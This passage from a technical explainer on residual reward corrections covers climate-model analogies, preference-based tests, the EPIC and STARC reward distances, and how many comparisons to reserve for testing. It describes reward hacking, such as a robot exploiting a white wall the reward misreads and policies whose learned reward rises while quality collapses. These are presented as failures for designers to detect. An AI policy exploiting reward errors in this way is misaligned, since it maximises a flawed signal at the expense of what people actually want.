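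The other approach is to switch the correction off in unfamiliar conditions. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) describes a detector that does this. Earlier models had left out corrections to the winds because they caused instability, but leaving them out discarded useful information. With a well-tuned detector, temperature and rainfall forecasts improved for at least a year.

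Switching off the learned correction works because the uncorrected climate model is a safe fallback, which has errors but runs for years without breaking down. A proxy reward with a loophole may not be a safe fallback.

### Warmer climates

A warmer climate is the natural test of whether a learned term extrapolates. One neural network replaced the physics of all processes smaller than a grid cell, instead of correcting it. It worked well in climates 1 to 2 K warmer than its training data, but made large errors at 4 K. The problem remained when modellers forced such a network to obey conservation laws exactly. Those laws constrain how the network handles energy and water, but they don't determine where clouds form in a climate it has never seen.

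The simplest remedy is to include the warmer climate in training. Modellers trained the correction for a coarse model with 200 km cells on four climates at once, with sea surfaces 4 K colder than today's, the same as today's, 4 K warmer and 8 K warmer. In all four, the correction reduced the uncorrected physics model's error in the pattern of rainfall over land by 8–28% and of land temperature by 19–25%, but it made no difference to rainfall over the ocean. These gains are useful, but they aren't evidence of extrapolation because all four climates were in the training data.

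A second remedy is to choose inputs whose range stays the same in a new climate. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, or 31% more after 4 K of warming. A network that takes the amount of vapour as input will therefore receive values outside the range of its training data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, stays mostly between 0 and 100% in any climate. If clouds depend mainly on how close the air is to saturation, a rule learned from relative humidity should still hold in a warmer climate.

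The same choice arises with rewards. If the delivery robot learns its wet-floor correction as a function of its coordinates, the correction is useless in a new building. It may also be harmful if it makes the robot avoid a dry corridor with the same coordinates as an old puddle. If the correction depends on the depth of water under the wheels, the robot can use it unchanged in the new building.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) goes further and builds in part of the physics. Its models are learned simulators of charged particles, not corrections to an existing simulator. The designer specifies how a particle's charge enters the equations, and the model learns the rest. The paper examines whether the simulator can predict the behavior of particles with charges absent from the training data, such as charges of the opposite sign.

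The simulator with this supplied structure extrapolated the governing law. A less structured model handled a new mixture of familiar charges but did not extrapolate the law. The structured simulator also failed when the test changed a quantity whose role the designer had not specified, although a version given the missing relationship succeeded.

The supplied structure can also be wrong, but the error is then easy to see because the model fits the data poorly. When the designer assumed a quadratic energy and the true energy was quartic, the smallest achievable fitting error rose by four orders of magnitude. With a strong enough quartic part, the structured model fitted worse than an ordinary neural network of the same capacity. A flexible correction makes such an error harder to notice, because the model then fits the data however wrong the physics is. Designers who add one should therefore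 also check how large it has become.

### Forecasting and optimising

The comparison with rewards has an important limit, because training a policy on a corrected reward favours any behaviour that the reward overrates. A climate model with a learned correction can also drift into unfamiliar states, but nothing selects those states *because* the correction is wrong there.

Suppose the simple machine's owner earns 1 for each unit of work and pays 0.5 for each unit of effort, up to a maximum effort of 12. The best effort is about 2.8, for a profit of 0.20. The corrected model is accurate for efforts up to 4, so it correctly predicts what the machine will do at 2.8. Far beyond 4, the correction fades and the model predicts 0.565 units of work per unit of effort. If the owner uses the model to find the most profitable effort, the result is 12, with a predicted profit of 0.78 but an actual loss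 of 1.13.

TossingBot also optimises, since it chooses where to grip each object, but the actual throw determines whether a grip counts as a success. In simulation, a robot with only the ballistic formula learned to grip hammers closer to their centre of mass, so training moved it towards throws that the formula predicts more accurately. A policy trained on r0 + g gets no such check from actual outcomes between labels.

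## How can a corrected reward be tested before it is relied on?

Nothing outside the reward checks a policy trained on the corrected reward r0 + g, so the designer has to test that reward first. An obvious test is to measure how often it agrees with held-out preferences. A reward that fails this test needs more work, but one that passes can still produce a bad policy.

### Why accuracy on held-out preferences is not enough

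Suppose a cleaning robot's corrected reward is right everywhere except in front of one white wall, which looks like a clean floor on camera. The corrected reward gives 1 point per step there, although the true reward is 0. Proper cleaning earns 0.5 points per step under both rewards. The held-out preferences compare clips of earlier policies, and one clip in 1,000 shows the robot at the wall.

Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a clip. The reward therefore ranks at least 99.8% of held-out pairs correctly if people's choices contain no mistakes, and its average error on the held-out clips is 0.001 points per step. But a policy trained on this reward drives to the wall and stays there. If it spends 950 of 1,000 steps at the wall, it collects 950 points under the corrected reward and none under the true one, while proper cleaning would have earned 500. The corrected reward's average error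 over those 1,000 steps is 0.95 points per step, 950 times its error on the held-out clips. If the earlier policies had visited the wall half as often, the measured error would have been half as large, but the trained policy would have been just as bad.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms. A reward that predicts well on the data used to fit it can predict badly on the behaviour of the policy that maximises it. Collecting more preferences of the same kind doesn't help much. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, even under favourable assumptions, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers people's choice probabilities only for the kinds of pairs that people compared.

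Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how severe this problem can be. They learned whole rewards, rather than corrections to a proxy, for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 scripted preferences for each. They then trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
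|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore used the signed distance from spoon to mouth. This distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the face, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. A proxy based on the absolute distance might have prevented this, if the correction didn't outweigh it.

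For language models, too, a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well the trained policy will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar scores on standard benchmarks. The policy trained with one kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed in quality even though its reward rose steadily. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance.

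Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that the harm from an error also depends on the policy. If a reward gives a bad answer the wrong score but still scores it below the policy's average, training will usually avoid that answer. Underrating a mediocre answer can help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it and stop improving. Versions of accuracy that account for these effects usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

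### Is the correction worth having?

A designer can test whether the correction was useful by comparing the resulting policy with policies trained on other rewards, using the same number of labels, the same tuning effort and several random seeds. A good policy doesn't by itself prove that the correction helped, since the proxy alone might have done as well.

| Comparison | If it does as well as r0 + g | If it does much worse |
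|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | The correction adds nothing | The proxy needs correcting |
| Correction alone | g has learned the whole task | The policy still needs the proxy |
| Reward from scratch, same labels | The proxy saves no labels | The proxy helps learning or exploration |
| Fine-tuned proxy | Freezing the proxy is unnecessary | Fine-tuning loses something useful |
| Shuffled proxy | The benefit doesn't come from the proxy's information | The proxy's information matters |
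| Negated proxy | The labels can overrule a misleading proxy | The correction is too small or the labels too few |

If the proxy alone does better than r0 + g, the correction is making the reward worse, and the designer should suspect noisy labels or a badly chosen scale.

"Correction alone" means fitting g together with r0, then training a policy on g without r0. This differs from learning a reward from scratch, where r0 is not used in the fit. If r0 was already nearly right, g is close to zero, and a policy trained on g alone should fail. The most favourable result for a residual model is that policies trained on r0 or g alone fail, but a policy trained on their sum succeeds.

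A shuffled proxy gives each state another state's value, so it has the same range and average as the original but no useful information. The assignment must stay fixed during training, or the values average out. A negated proxy is a harder test because it consistently favours the wrong behaviour. Cao and colleagues' ablations on robot arms included a negated proxy and random numbers, but not a fixed shuffle.

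Another useful control is a placebo. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, edited a language model's reward model to raise or lower the reward for features such as headings and lists. They also retrained the reward model on the same pairs with labels computed from its own old scores, so that its preferences stayed the same. Any difference between the edited models and this placebo then comes from the edit, not the retraining. For a residual model, the designer can fit g to choices simulated from r0. The fitted g should be close to zero. If it changes the policy as much as the real correction does, the real correction's apparent effect may be noise.

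### Measuring the distance to the true reward

Training so many policies takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to compare two reward functions directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by ten changes its values but not how it ranks policies, and a reward with values close to zero is almost equal to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. A useful distance should stay the same when a reward is multiplied by a positive constant or when a shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to it.

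Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The terms in brackets cancel any shaping. For example, take a robot that is either in a corridor or at its goal and gets 1 point for every step that ends at the goal. The shaped version adds a shaping term with Φ = 2 at the goal, Φ = 0 in the corridor and γ = 0.9.

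| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | C of either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to corridor | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Corridor to goal | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Goal to corridor | 0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

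Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the second reward loses at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

of the true return. Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is a number such that neither reward's optimal policy makes any step more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when D is below 1/(8K). With perfect coverage, K is 1 and the correlation must exceed 0.97. In the white-wall example, K is about 950, and D would have to be below 0.00013.

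Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in a maze using the Mirage reward, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random policy's steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
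| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the better of the two rewards when tested on steps from the random policy or from the expert. Its error shows up only on the mixture, where the robot often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal.

EPIC has another weakness when one of the rewards is learned. It pairs states at random, so it evaluates steps that could never happen, such as a jump across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps because they are outside the training data. In a residual model, g is therefore unreliable on these steps, though r0 may still be sensible.

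Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, addressed this by using the environment's own transitions. One version of their distance starts from

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states that can actually follow, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy expects from state s. Dividing each result by its size removes the scale, and the distance between the two is the final score. It is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, whereas EPIC gives no bound relative to that gap.

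In small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for this version and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates are harder to interpret in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been zero. The method still ranked four alternatives in the expected order.

Measuring a corrected reward's error with either distance requires the true reward on every sampled step, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Both distances can still compare r0 with r0 + g without the true reward. If the distance between them is zero, the correction makes no meaningful difference. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since a reward is more likely to be right if several methods arrive at a similar one. As with ensembles, agreement is weaker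 evidence if the models share a proxy.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), needs only preferences. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it, the score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P and Q count the pairs on which the reward agrees and disagrees with people, and X and Y count the pairs tied only under the reward or only in people's judgement. Without ties, 90% agreement gives a score of 0.8. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes it as a very cheap filter for new rewards if a large set of preferences already exists. It handles ties and is easy to compare across studies, but it measures agreement on the available pairs, so it would miss the white wall too.

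### Tests that need few labels

Scarce test labels are best used on the finished policy's own behaviour. Random clips almost never show the white wall, but if a policy exploits it in half of its runs, five runs have a 97% chance of showing it. People can compare these runs with runs of a reference policy. If they prefer the reference run but the corrected reward ranks it lower, the reward is wrong. If the corrected reward also ranks the reference run higher, the reward may be fine and the training has failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues used the same check to show that their rewards were at fault. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward failed but scored 45 points under that reward, while the successful policy scored 3.

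Finding where the correction g is large requires no labels. The designer computes g at every step of the trained policy's runs and looks at the situations with the highest and lowest values. A large negative value at a known loophole is a good sign, while a value near zero there means the repair hasn't worked. A large positive value far from any label is a reason to request a label there. A constant or a shaping term can also make g look large, so it is best to remove these first with one of the conversions above.

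Saliency maps highlight the inputs that most affect a network's output, so they can explain a surprising reward value. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used them to find a learned reward that relied on the wrong feature, even though policies trained on it performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. In a slightly changed environment, that reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys its goal.

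For language models, the values of g can also predict what training will do. Wang and colleagues show that early in training, a feature of the answers, such as length, changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured among answers to the same prompt. In a residual model, the change in reward is g. If g gives 0.5 points more to the two longer of four answers, its covariance with length is positive and answers should get longer. In 36 training runs, this method explained 82% of the change in the features after 200 steps. They left out two of their eight edits to the reward, which had made answers grow out of control.

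Another test is to freeze the reward and train new policies on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this with a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. When the original policy practised more between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward performed worse. They suspect that most of the labelled clips then showed good running, so the reward had little information about the clumsy movements of an untrained robot. In a residual model, r0 could still guide such a robot, and the rewards repaired by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did train new policies successfully. A reward that fails this test is unsafe to reuse, though the failure may not matter if the designer needs only the original policy.

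Training for longer than planned also helps, because short runs can be misleading. Wang and colleagues forecast how much each of their edits would widen the gap between the reward and the scores of two stronger reward models. The forecasts ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that errors on some answers barely affect training if those answers are rare enough at the start. But the starting probability their proof allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' insulin policy got worse only after extended training. A designer can detect such a decline by asking people to compare runs from the planned stopping point with later ones. If the corrected reward keeps rising while people prefer the earlier runs, the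 policy has started to exploit an error.

### How many comparisons to reserve

Suppose a corrected reward that agrees with people 90% of the time is good enough and one that agrees 80% of the time is not. With 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 18, the worse reward passes 21% of the time and the better one fails 32% of the time. To reduce both risks to about 5%, the designer needs

n = [1.645 · (√(0.8 · 0.2) + √(0.9 · 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 133

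comparisons, with a pass mark of 114. The square roots measure how much the result of a single comparison varies, and a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. If a 20% risk of rejecting the better reward is acceptable, 83 comparisons are enough.

Judges' mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If judges give the wrong answer at random in 10% of pairs, the measured agreement is 82% for the better reward and 74% for the worse one. Telling the two rewards apart then takes 287 comparisons.

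Testing whether the correction improves on the proxy takes far fewer labels if people judge only the pairs that the two rewards rank differently. Suppose the corrected reward r0 + g ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the proxy r0 ranks 80% correctly. They might disagree on 14% of pairs, with the corrected reward right on 12% and the proxy right on 2%. The designer can find these pairs without labels. The corrected reward should be right on about six out of seven of them, and about 16 comparisons can distinguish that from an even split. These comparisons don't measure how often r0 + g is right overall, because they leave out the pairs on which the rewards agree, where both could be wrong.

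These numbers assume independent comparisons. Comparing each of 12 runs with each of 12 others gives 144 pairs, but a single unusual run affects 12 of them, so it is better to use new runs for each pair. The reserved labels also have to be kept out of the data used to fit g. Once a designer has used them to change g, they are training data, and testing the next version requires new labels.
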